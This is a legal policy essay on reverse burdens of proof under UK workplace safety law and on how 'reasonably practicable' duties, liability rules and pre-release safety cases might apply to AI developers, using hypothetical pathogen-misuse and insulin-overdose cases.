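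Australia's national model law puts the burden of proof on the prosecution. A 2008 review recommended that the prosecution prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. Safety Solutions' *National OHS Review Report released* explains that this would leave no defences under the Act. Fully Loaded's *The burden of proof will be shifted on to prosecutors* reports that the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry welcomed the proposals, while the unions wanted to follow Queensland and New South Wales. Safe Work Australia's *Explanatory Memorandum Model WHS Act* (2022) confirms that the model law includes "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the primary duty. Duty-holders must also consider whether a precaution's cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". The Australian law shows that a legislature can adopt language that favours safety without making the defendant prove its case.

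| Law | Who proves what was reasonably practicable | Must the prosecution identify the missing precaution? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 Act, sections 2 and 3 | Defendant | Not as part of the offence, though it must give fair notice of its case |
| New South Wales 1983 Act, after *Kirk* | Defendant | Yes |
| Australian model law | Prosecution | Yes, in effect, because it must prove that the defendant could reasonably have done more |

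The High Court of Australia's *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012) illustrates the difference the burden can make. It concerned Victoria's 2004 Act, which also puts the burden on the prosecution. Baiada, a chicken processor, had hired one contractor to catch chickens at a farm and another to drive them to its plant. An unlicensed worker was moving crates with a forklift when some fell and killed the truck driver, Mario Azzopardi.

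Baiada called no witnesses. Its barrister argued that it could rely on experienced contractors, but the jury convicted it. The High Court quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that hiring the contractors was not enough. The prosecution could not prove a breach just by showing that Baiada could have taken a further step that might have had some effect on safety. In Britain, Baiada would have had to prove that relying on the contractors was enough, so calling no witnesses would have been much riskier.

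### Whether enforcement suffered

The best available evidence comes from Queensland, where the prosecution took on the burden of proof in 2012. In a submission to a national review, the Queensland Government (2018) reported that the state's safety regulator began 98 prosecutions in 2011–12 and 67 in 2016–17, a fall of almost a third. The government accepted that the fall might have several causes, but thought the change in the burden "had a direct impact".

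The figures do not establish this, because Queensland introduced a new safety statute at the same time and the submission makes no comparison with Victoria, where the prosecution had the burden throughout. A fall in prosecutions also does not show that workplaces became more dangerous, since in some of the cases no longer prosecuted the employer may have been one who had probably done enough. Comparing conviction and injury rates across states that did and did not change the rule would be much more informative.

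Queensland's government asked the national review to collect evidence of this sort and consider restoring the reverse burden. An earlier state review had found "a not-insignificant case" for doing so, but concluded that it would be problematic for Queensland to act alone. In *Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws*, Boland (2018) found the laws "largely operating as intended". Her covering letter lists reforms to penalties, sentencing and insurance against fines, along with a new offence of industrial manslaughter, but not a return to the reverse burden.

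### What could change the rule

Only the Supreme Court can depart from *Chargot*. The defendants in *AH Ltd* could not take their case there because the Court of Appeal had refused them permission to appeal. A later defendant would need the Court of Appeal to hear a full appeal and certify that it raised a point of law of general public importance. The defendant would then need permission from either the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court.

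The Supreme Court could uphold section 40 and answer Hodivala's arguments, or read the section down so that it imposes only an evidential burden. It might read it down only for individuals who face prison, though it would have to explain how "the accused" could mean different things for a director and a company. If the Court thought the wording too clear to read down, it could declare section 40 incompatible with the Convention. The section would then stay in force until Parliament changed it.

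Without waiting for a court, Parliament could put the burden on the prosecution, as Australia's model law does, or limit the reverse burden to companies. It could also keep section 40 and adopt the rule in *Kirk*, so that the prosecution had to name the precautions it said were missing. This would add little work for HSE's prosecutors, who usually present evidence of those precautions anyway, and a defendant would no longer have to rule out precautions that nobody had mentioned.

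## Applying the weighing to an AI developer

The general duties in the 1974 Act are not limited to particular technologies, so they could cover a company that builds AI models. HSE already applies them to AI in the workplace. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risks, including cyberattack, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE hopes that employers will eventually manage AI risk "in the same way as any other risk", and it planned to publish guidance on how the law applies to AI in 2026/27. HSE's statement on AI covers employers that use it and firms that put it into workplace equipment, but does not mention developers that train general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

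### Whether sections 3 and 6 reach a developer

Section 6, on articles for use at work, looks more promising. In 2018 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it applied to AI that controls machinery, designs articles for the workplace or supports decisions affecting people's safety. The government replied that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software" and that suppliers had to develop their own tests to show that their products were safe (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*). The charity Carnegie UK (2024) quoted the reply in evidence to a parliamentary committee. A later questioner asked how AI software supplied to the Department for Work and Pensions itself had been tested, but the answer, also on Parallel Parliament, did not include any examples of testing.

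The Act's wording is less clear than the government's reply, and a minister's answer does not bind a court. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2018) explains that section 6 covers "plant" (machinery, equipment or appliances) designed for use by people at work, and its components. Software that steers a warehouse robot easily counts as a component. A language model that an accountant uses through a web browser is harder to call equipment. HSE says section 6 applies only where more specific product safety law does not.

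If a model does count, section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* suits it fairly well. The developer would have to research the model's risks, test it, tell customers how to use it safely, and give them new information if a serious risk became known. A British importer of an American model would be responsible for design decisions made in America. A firm that built on another developer's model could rely on that developer's tests where this was reasonable.

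The main obstacle is that section 6 requires an article to be safe when "a person at work" is using or maintaining it. That duty does not cover someone at home who uses a chatbot to plan an attack.

Section 3 has no such limit. It protects anyone whom an employer's undertaking may affect. It also applies beyond industrial accidents. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under it after officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes. Training and releasing a model is clearly part of a developer's undertaking. The developer would argue that the attacker, not the company, created the danger. Veolia lost a similar argument about a stranger's bad driving, but it had sent its worker to stand beside the traffic. A customer's deliberate crime is further removed from a developer's own conduct. A foreign developer could also argue that it conducts its undertaking outside Great Britain.

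Even if section 3 applies, HSE may not want to use it. HSE's *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* describes the section's scope as "very broad" and generally gives lower priority to cases outside HSE's main areas, which include construction and major hazards. A prosecution over the misuse of a model is therefore unlikely, though legally arguable.

### New South Wales

New South Wales has written AI into its workplace safety law. The *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of such systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. If a system allocates work, the business must consider whether this leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures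 or surveillance, or unlawful discrimination. For example, a warehouse operator whose software sets the pace of work would have to consider whether that pace was injuring people.

The bill became law on 18 February 2026, but its main duties did not start then. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, they start on a date to be proclaimed, after the regulator issues guidelines on how union officials may inspect these systems. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* indicates that the regulator was still working on them in mid-2026. The law firm Holding Redlich thinks the government could bring the duties into force without waiting for the guidelines. The bill's commencement clause supports this because it requires only a proclamation.

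The timing matters less than it seems, because "reasonably practicable" already applies to AI at work in New South Wales through the state's general duty to workers. According to the legal journal LSJ, this duty has always required businesses to do what is reasonably practicable, and the new section makes clear that it covers digital systems. But the duty falls on the business that uses the system, even if, as Holding Redlich points out, an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work. It does not make the algorithm's developer responsible for everyone its product might harm.

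Other Australian laws may follow. In October 2026, the ACTU welcomed a safety review that proposed new protections from AI at work (*Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*). According to the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, the Australian government has promised AI legislation with mandatory protections and its own regulator.

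### Laws written for AI developers

Laws aimed at the most capable models mostly leave the developer to decide how much safety is enough. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) sets out the main ones for AI company staff.

California's SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The developer must follow that framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* explains that a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

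The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that signatories must judge each risk against criteria for what is acceptable, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and give reasons for going ahead with a release.

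| Law or code | Position in late 2026 | Main test of whether a developer has done enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 Act | In force, but its reach to developers is uncertain | Whether doing more was reasonably practicable |
| SB 53 | In force | Whether the developer followed its own published framework |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| EU Code | Enforcement due from August 2026 | Whether the risk is acceptable under criteria the developer has defined, with a safety margin |

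The difference matters most when a model is below the developer's own danger threshold. SB 53 usually requires nothing more of a developer that has followed its framework, but a duty to do what is reasonably practicable would still require it to add any safeguard whose burden was small relative to the risk it removed.

California came closer to that kind of duty in 2024 with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms and made them liable if they failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

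### A four-week delay

Suppose Parliament gave AI developers a duty like section 3 that clearly covered misuse. A developer is about to publish a model that anyone can download. Its tests show that the model could help a moderately skilled person make a dangerous pathogen. Another round of training would make the model much less useful for this but delay the release by four weeks.

The developer could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable, because its own tests had revealed the danger. SB 53 and the EU Code also list biological weapons among the risks that developers must manage. After *Tangerine*, a foreseeable general danger would be enough, even if the developer could not predict who would misuse the model or how. The developer would have a stronger argument that misuse was unforeseeable if nobody had thought to test for that kind of misuse, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods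 for anticipating misuse as immature.

Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that, over the model's two-year useful life, someone uses it to cause an outbreak that would not otherwise have happened and that kills 2,500 people. That is 25 expected deaths. If each death is valued at an illustrative £2 million, the risk amounts to £50 million.

The safeguard would remove only part of that risk, because people who download a model can retrain it and undo some of its protections. If the extra training prevented 60% of the harm, it would be worth £30 million. Under *Marshall*, a court could also consider whether the safeguard would create a false sense of security, for instance by leading the developer to stop looking for signs of misuse.

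Lord Justice Asquith counted time as part of the sacrifice, so the delay counts, though it is harder to say how much. A model loses value quickly as rivals release better ones, so the developer may never recover four weeks of sales, whereas a platform that stops production can still extract the oil later. Suppose the developer would lose £75 million in profit.

A court might be able to decide the question from current practice, without these figures. If most comparable developers already used the safeguard, this one would struggle to justify leaving it out. It would also struggle to call a four-week wait extraordinary, since the EU Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, according to Kodama and Chen. But if no other developer used the safeguard, the court would have to weigh the risk against the cost.

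The delay would cost 2.5 times what it is worth. On Lord Reid's approach, the developer has a respectable argument for releasing the model now, because the danger is unlikely, the expense would be considerable and the protection would be incomplete, much as in *Marshall*. The developer might still lose, since a court looking at all the circumstances could give weight to the fact that thousands of strangers would bear the risk while the developer took the profit.

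On HSE's reading, the answer depends on the disproportion factor. With a factor of 10, which HSE suggests for high risks to the public, the developer would have to accept a loss of up to £300 million, so it would have to wait. With a factor of 2, for low risks to the public, it could go ahead. It is unclear which factor applies, because the danger to any particular person is tiny but thousands could die at once.

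| Cost of the delay | Cost compared with benefit | Plain reasonableness | Gross disproportion, factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £20 million | 0.7 times | Must wait | Must wait |
| £75 million | 2.5 times | Can probably release | Must wait |
| £400 million | 13 times | Can release | Can release |

The form of the release may matter more than the reading of the statute. If the developer kept the model on its own servers, it could release the model now and add the safeguard four weeks later. Waiting would then prevent only the first four weeks of exposure. If the risk were spread evenly over two years, preventing that exposure would be worth about £2 million, and a £75 million delay would fail both tests. But a developer can't add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded.

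The developer would also have to consider cheaper alternatives to a full delay. It might offer the model only to vetted customers for the four weeks, which would bring in some revenue and keep most of the protection. Under HSE's approach, the developer would still have to delay fully if that left less risk and the cost was not grossly disproportionate. Under Lord Reid's, having an alternative that was nearly as safe would be a good reason to reject the full delay.

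### What such a duty would add

A duty of this kind can work without an agreed probability, at least when a safeguard is cheap. In the example, an equally effective safeguard costing £100,000 would be worth having if the chance of an outbreak were above 1 in 30,000, so estimates of 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000 would both justify it. This is useful for AI because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, some risks, such as loss of control over a model, have no relevant historical data.

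The duty would also tighten without new legislation. If researchers found a way to do the extra training in two days, the cost of the delay would fall to a small fraction of £75 million, and the developer would probably have to accept the delay on either reading. A fixed rule listing approved safeguards would stay the same until someone amended it. If the courts followed *Baker*, a developer that knew more than its rivals about a danger could not defend itself by showing that it had followed the industry norm.

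That last rule could discourage developers from investigating. Section 6 contains a partial remedy. It requires designers and manufacturers to carry out "any necessary research" to discover risks. An AI statute could copy that wording, so that failing to do the research would itself be a breach.

The duty would apply well before release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adopted safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. They think this work focuses too much on whether a finished model passes its tests. They compare it with aviation, where an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument.

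In the pathogen example, a developer that thinks about safety only at the end has to choose between a four-week delay and a weaker safeguard. If it had removed dangerous material from the training data months earlier, it might have obtained similar protection with much less sacrifice. A court applying a duty that covers the whole undertaking could take that earlier choice into account. The duty could also cover models that a company uses internally but never releases. Ziosi and colleagues say that the most advanced systems are often deployed internally first, and that outsiders know little about how companies make those decisions.

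### If the harm is human extinction

The weighing is much harder if a model might kill everyone. Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity of the harm appear infinite. They think the ALARP principle eases the problem, because a company may deploy a system once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained.

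The weighing does not work if the severity of the harm is infinite. Any reduction in the chance of an infinite harm is worth an infinite amount, so no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. Someone has to put a finite value on the harm before ALARP can help.

Even a finite value for extinction would justify large costs for very small reductions in risk. Eight billion deaths at £2 million each come to £16 quadrillion, without counting future generations. On a plain balance of cost against benefit, a £75 million delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 213 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the threshold falls to about 1 in 2 billion, and nobody can measure probabilities that small.

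One reply is that a court weighs a particular precaution and the difference it would make. The extra training in the example reduces the risk from home-made pathogens, but may do nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control. A developer would have to adopt only measures with a real prospect of reducing the risk, not every measure that someone associated with extinction. Under *Chargot*, it could also disregard fanciful dangers.

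However, never releasing the model is also a precaution, and it would certainly prevent the dangers that come from release. If this would cost the developer £50 billion, then on a plain balance the developer would have to abandon any release that carried more than about a 1-in-320,000 chance of extinction. With a disproportion factor of 10, the limit would be about 1 in 3 million.

These limits are strict but not absurd. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. A law that prohibited a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone would not forbid everything, and many people would want such a law. The difficulty is that a developer may have no credible way to show whether its model is within the limit.

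It would be better to treat extinction separately. HSE's framework already has a band of unacceptable risks, to which ALARP does not apply. Parliament or a regulator could decide which evidence of extreme danger rules out a release, and leave "reasonably practicable" to govern the precautions for everything else. A public body would then make the most important decision, and it has more legitimacy to do so than a company or a jury, though the evidence would be no better.

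### When the industry sets its own standard

HSE avoids most of these calculations by relying on good practice, but AI developers largely decide for themselves what counts as good practice. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies usually decide whether a risk is acceptable by using capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger further safeguards. Some companies treat reaching a threshold as a reason not to release a model, while others treat it as a reason to tighten security. Many leave out the safety margins that regulators expect.

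Some developers also measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. If the baseline is a competitor's model, each company can release a model slightly more dangerous than the last and report very little added risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk rises without anyone detecting it.

Neither the courts nor HSE treats common practice as a complete defence, which gives some protection against this. But *Baker* shows how much weight judges may give to an accepted standard, even when figures showing the harm are available.

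A model's marginal risk depends on what rivals have already released. If a rival has published an equally capable model without the safeguard, an attacker could use that one, so a four-week delay might prevent almost no deaths. On either reading, the developer would then have a good case for going ahead. The rival could have made the same argument if the developer's model had come out first. Each company could be right that its own safeguard would achieve little, although the public would be much safer if both adopted one.

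The weighing can't easily deal with this because it considers one duty-holder at a time. A regulator could deal with it by recognising the safeguard as good practice for everyone. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, a public authority rather than each company decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable. An AI regulator would need enough expertise to set a standard without copying what the leading companies already do, and it could not bind developers outside its jurisdiction.

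### What counts as the sacrifice

A developer that delayed its model might lose customers to a rival, and the public would wait longer for any benefits from it. The law is unclear on whether either of these counts in the weighing.

HSE excludes costs that fall on other people, which suggests that a developer could not count the model's value to its users. That would be a serious omission for a technology that might speed up medical research. The developer could still count some of the lost benefit as an effect on safety. If access four weeks earlier would save ten lives, the net benefit of the delay in the example would fall from £30 million to £10 million. *Marshall* supports this approach, because the House of Lords considered the harm that props might do as well as the good.

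Other benefits, such as convenience or economic growth, are harder to include. Section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 lets a court hearing a claim for negligence or breach of statutory duty consider whether a precaution might prevent a "desirable activity", but it does not apply to prosecutions. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed a similar consideration for nuclear safety, so Parliament could include one in a duty for AI developers. But a developer could then make almost any precaution look unreasonable by promising large enough benefits, which are at least as speculative as the harms.

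Competitive position deserves less weight. Profit lost during the delay is an ordinary cost, but if a developer could also count the loss of its lead, the companies facing the most competition would owe the public the least protection. HSE disregards a firm's ability to pay for much the same reason. If the duty applied to every developer, a rival facing the same danger would have to delay too, and much of the competitive loss would disappear, although foreign rivals would remain a problem. A developer might fairly argue that losing ground to a more reckless company would make the public less safe, but it would need evidence for this, as for any other claim about risk.

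### The Online Safety Act precedent

Britain has already tried to adapt the 1974 Act to a fast-moving technology. In work for the Carnegie UK Trust from 2018, the law professor Lorna Woods and the former civil servant William Perrin argued that social media companies should owe their users a statutory duty of care. They drew on the 1974 Act because it sets a general aim and leaves companies to work out how to meet it, so Parliament would not have to predict every hazard. The government's 2019 Online Harms White Paper adopted the idea of a duty of care.

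The Online Safety Act 2023 did not include the single general duty. The heading to Part 3 keeps the phrase "duties of care", but that part contains many separate duties about matters such as illegal content and the protection of children. Parliament also did not adopt "so far as is reasonably practicable" as the general standard. Section 10, for example, requires services to use "proportionate" measures against illegal content. Whether a measure is proportionate depends in particular on the company's "size and capacity" and the findings of its own risk assessment.

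The difficulty arose partly because the Act regulates speech. People disagree about which lawful posts are harmful, and a broad duty to prevent harm alarmed defenders of free expression. A duty on AI developers limited to death and physical injury would avoid much of that dispute, though it would leave out harms such as discrimination.

The new term "proportionate" gives safety no stated advantage over cost, and the reference to size departs from the principle in *R v Howe* that a poorer firm owes the same care as a rich one. In the pathogen example, a start-up could argue that it could not afford a four-week delay, although its model would be just as dangerous as a large company's.

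Under section 49, a service that takes the measures recommended in the regulator Ofcom's codes is treated as complying with the corresponding duty. This gives companies certainty, but the duty becomes stricter only when Ofcom revises a code. If an AI statute copied section 49, a developer that had followed the official code could release its model without the extra training, even if its own researchers had just found a way to do it in two days.

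## Whether AI developers should have to prove they did enough

The pathogen example supplied figures for the risk, the cost of the delay and the effect of the safeguard, but in a real case somebody would have to prove them. If a prosecutor charged an AI developer under section 3 or 6 of the 1974 Act, section 40 would put much of that burden on the developer. Parliament could also write the same rule into a new statute. The courts upheld section 40 largely because duty-holders choose their activity and know the facts about it. Both reasons seem to apply more strongly to AI companies than to the plant hire firm in *Davies*.

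### The developer chose the activity

In *Davies*, the Court of Appeal reasoned that people who choose to operate in a regulated field, probably for gain, must accept the controls that go with it. A large AI developer fits this description because it chooses to train more capable models and hopes to profit from them. The strangers those models might harm have no say in that choice.

But choice explains only why the law may impose a duty, not why the developer should have to prove that it complied. People choose to drive, yet the prosecution still has to prove that they drove carelessly. The words "probably for gain" also don't describe a university group that publishes a model free of charge, although its model could be just as dangerous.

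### The developer holds the facts

The best recent evidence on who holds the facts comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers.

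METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

There is a serious reason for the redactions, since details of how one company speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same, and a faster race might be more dangerous for everyone. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each concern mattered. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

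Anthropic's claims about its research speed show how much private evidence can matter. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was not clearly false, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also suggested that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

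METR was studying the pace of research, not an accident, but a court deciding whether a developer did enough would need similar material, such as unpublished test results and training records. Anthropic had also given evaluators access voluntarily, and outsiders would know even less about a company that gave no access.

However, a developer may hold the facts without knowing what they show. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. A plant hire firm can say what it would have cost to post someone behind a reversing digger, but an AI developer with every relevant record may still not know whether another month of safety training would have worked.

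The developer does not have all the expertise either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and decided that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, its questions and how it framed them. Outsiders could find these faults once they had the material, but they had no legal right to it.

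### Whether anyone else can test what the developer did

The public can try a released model but can't examine the decisions behind it or the models a company doesn't release. Even METR worked from records and interviews, and it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests.

A prosecutor would be in a much stronger position, because section 20 of the 1974 Act gives inspectors powers of entry and investigation. A developer could not redact a document before handing it over merely because it would interest a competitor. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026) suggested in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get the full METR report and whatever else the company knows.

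Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons not to publish the information, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from an inspector who must keep it confidential, and Anthropic has begun giving METR "employee-like access". Secrecy is therefore primarily an argument for compulsory inspection, which would leave the burden of proof on the prosecution but make it easier to meet.

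An inspector can seize a test report, but not the results of a test the developer never ran. If the developer never tried the extra month of training, perhaps nobody will ever know whether it would have helped, and the side with the burden of proof will lose, as the Coal Board did in *Edwards*. The best reason for applying section 40 to AI is that it puts this burden on the developer, which gives the developer a reason to find out while it still can.

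### Negligence and easier ways to prove it

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent, built on a general-purpose model, to adjust patients' insulin. One night it kills 12 patients with huge overdoses. The hospital's logs prove that the model chose the doses, but nobody can say why it chose them or whether another month of testing would have exposed the fault.

If the families sue the developer in negligence, they have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the deaths. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American courts usually treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. That would help the families if other developers ran the extra tests. If there is no settled practice and the evidence about the tests is evenly balanced, the families lose.

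Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for liability but would make it easier to prove. Under his "malfunction doctrine", a claimant could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, or did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong. A fatal overdose would surely qualify. English judges have long drawn a similar inference from unexplained accidents. In an 1865 case, bags of sugar fell from a warehouse hoist onto a man, and the court held that the accident itself was reasonable evidence of negligence.

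The doctrine would be less useful to victims of misuse. A model that helped an attacker may have done exactly what its user asked, and the parties would then argue about which safeguards the developer should have added.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability on developers of the most powerful AI models. It would cover only catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or over $1 billion of property damage. The 12 insulin deaths would not qualify unless the same developer's models caused at least 88 more within a year. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

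Claimants would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is often difficult. In an article that predates the bill, van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI and who never learns that AI was involved.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that proving negligence is "an impossible burden" because the evidence is held inside the developers' labs. "Impossible" is too strong, since a claimant can ask a court to order disclosure. The argument also does not justify strict liability, because a reverse burden of proof would address victims' lack of access to evidence while still sparing a developer that could prove it had done enough. To justify making that developer liable too, the institute needs its other argument, that frontier AI, like blasting, remains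 highly dangerous even when a company takes care.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability ignores the benefits a model brings to people who never pay the developer for them. He imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it may make the model refuse far more often than is good for users. Supporters of strict liability reply that governments can subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not reduce the developer's incentive to block these answers.

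His objection is persuasive for everyday uses but weaker against a rule that applies only after 100 deaths. Even under that rule, a developer would have some reason to block dual-use answers that might contribute to a catastrophe.

### Presuming a defect

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, falls between these two. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

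A court must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, if it broke mandatory safety rules, or if the defendant failed to obey a court order to disclose evidence. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proving them excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

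The insulin case looks like an obvious malfunction, so the developer would probably have to show that its model was not defective. Proof of reasonable care would not be enough, though in most member states the developer could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The disclosure rule is especially well suited to the problem METR met. A developer could keep its secrets from the court, but it would then start the case with a presumption against it.

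### A safety case before release

All these rules operate after someone has been hurt. van der Merwe and colleagues point out that damages can't exceed what a company can pay, so no liability rule gives it a proper incentive to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. A safety case puts the burden on the developer before anyone is hurt. If a regulator can refuse permission, the system stays off the market until the developer has shown that it is safe enough.

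Britain already requires this of offshore oil and gas operators. After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, new regulations required operators to submit a safety case to HSE, and they could not run an installation until HSE had accepted its safety case.

A defence under section 40 also requires the accused to justify its precautions, but usually after a single accident, when everyone in court knows what went wrong. A safety case is harder to write because it has to cover the ways a system might fail before anyone knows which will happen. But it leaves a dated record of whether the developer weighed risk against sacrifice before any accident, as *Edwards* requires.

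A regulator also has more options than a jury when it can't decide whether a developer did enough. The jury must convict under section 40, but the regulator can ask for another test or allow a release to a few hospitals first. METR's review in May shows how useful those options would be. The conclusion drawn from a weak staff survey may still be true, so the sensible response is to demand better evidence, but METR had no power to hold back a release while Anthropic produced it.

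A refusal also delays the developer and costs it money, but it is not a criminal conviction, so the presumption of innocence is not at stake. Companies already have to show that new medicines work and are safe enough before selling them, and few people consider that unjust.

| Rule | What the claimant or public authority must prove | What the developer must prove | Who loses if nobody can tell whether more was reasonable |
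| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Carelessness and causation | Nothing | The claimant |
| Negligence with a malfunction doctrine | The malfunction and causation | Nothing, though silence would be risky | Either side, depending on the jury |
| EU Directive | Defect and causation, unless the court presumes them | That a presumption is wrong, or that a defence applies | The developer, once a defect and causation are established |
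| Future of Life Institute's bill | Catastrophic harm and causation | Reasonable care is no defence | The developer |
| Section 40 | A duty and exposure to a material risk | That nothing more was reasonably practicable | The developer |
| Safety case with a power to refuse release | Nothing | That the system is safe enough | The developer, which has to wait |

### When a developer cannot explain its model

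A developer can defend its decisions under section 40 even if nobody can explain how its system behaves. It has to show that further precautions were not reasonably practicable, and it can use evidence about its tests, its monitoring and the alternatives it rejected. Doctors similarly used general anaesthetics for decades before anyone could explain how they worked, because experience showed what doses patients could tolerate.

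That comparison helps less with a general-purpose model. An anaesthetist gives a known drug for one purpose, while the developer of the insulin model may never have tested it on insulin. The developer could have restricted the model to uses it had tested, and a court would count that as a possible precaution. The hospital might bear most of the blame if the developer had warned against medical use.

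Sometimes a developer will have tested its model thoroughly and restricted it sensibly, but still be unable to show that one further step would have been useless or too expensive. A reverse burden would then hold it responsible for the limits of the science. One could reply that the developer knew those limits when it released the model, which is a fair reason to make it pay compensation but a weaker reason to send anyone to prison.

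### Paperwork and wilful ignorance

A reverse burden may favour the developer with the most paperwork. The survey that METR criticised shows that an impressive-looking document can contain little evidence about the risk, and jurors would find this harder to notice than METR did. Independent evaluators can help if they have real access and nothing to gain from a favourable answer. Anthropic accepts that its evaluators should not hold its shares.

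Ramakrishnan raises the more worrying possibility that the threat of liability will discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. A test that reveals a danger can become evidence against the company that ran it. A reverse burden has an advantage over ordinary negligence here, because a developer that ran no tests will find it harder to prove its defence under section 40, whereas the lack of evidence may help it in a negligence claim.

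This advantage disappears if the case never reaches the defence. The prosecution must first prove exposure to a material risk, and if nobody has yet been hurt, it may need the developer's own tests as evidence. A developer could therefore still gain by not testing for risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to be combined with regulation before release, with officials or independent experts checking that developers investigate properly. A safety case can provide this check, since a developer with no tests would have nothing to submit.

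### Prison

The objection from the presumption of innocence is stronger for AI. Juries will seldom be undecided about a familiar machine, because engineers can usually say how much a guard would have cost and what harm it would have prevented. With AI, the evidence may often be evenly balanced. A reverse burden would then decide more verdicts, and more defendants who had in fact done everything reasonably practicable would be convicted.

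The compromise suggested for section 40 would place a legal burden on companies and only an evidential burden on individuals who face prison. It suits AI better than most industries because the company controls the records and can pay for experts, while a safety manager who has left the company may not have access to the records or the money for experts.

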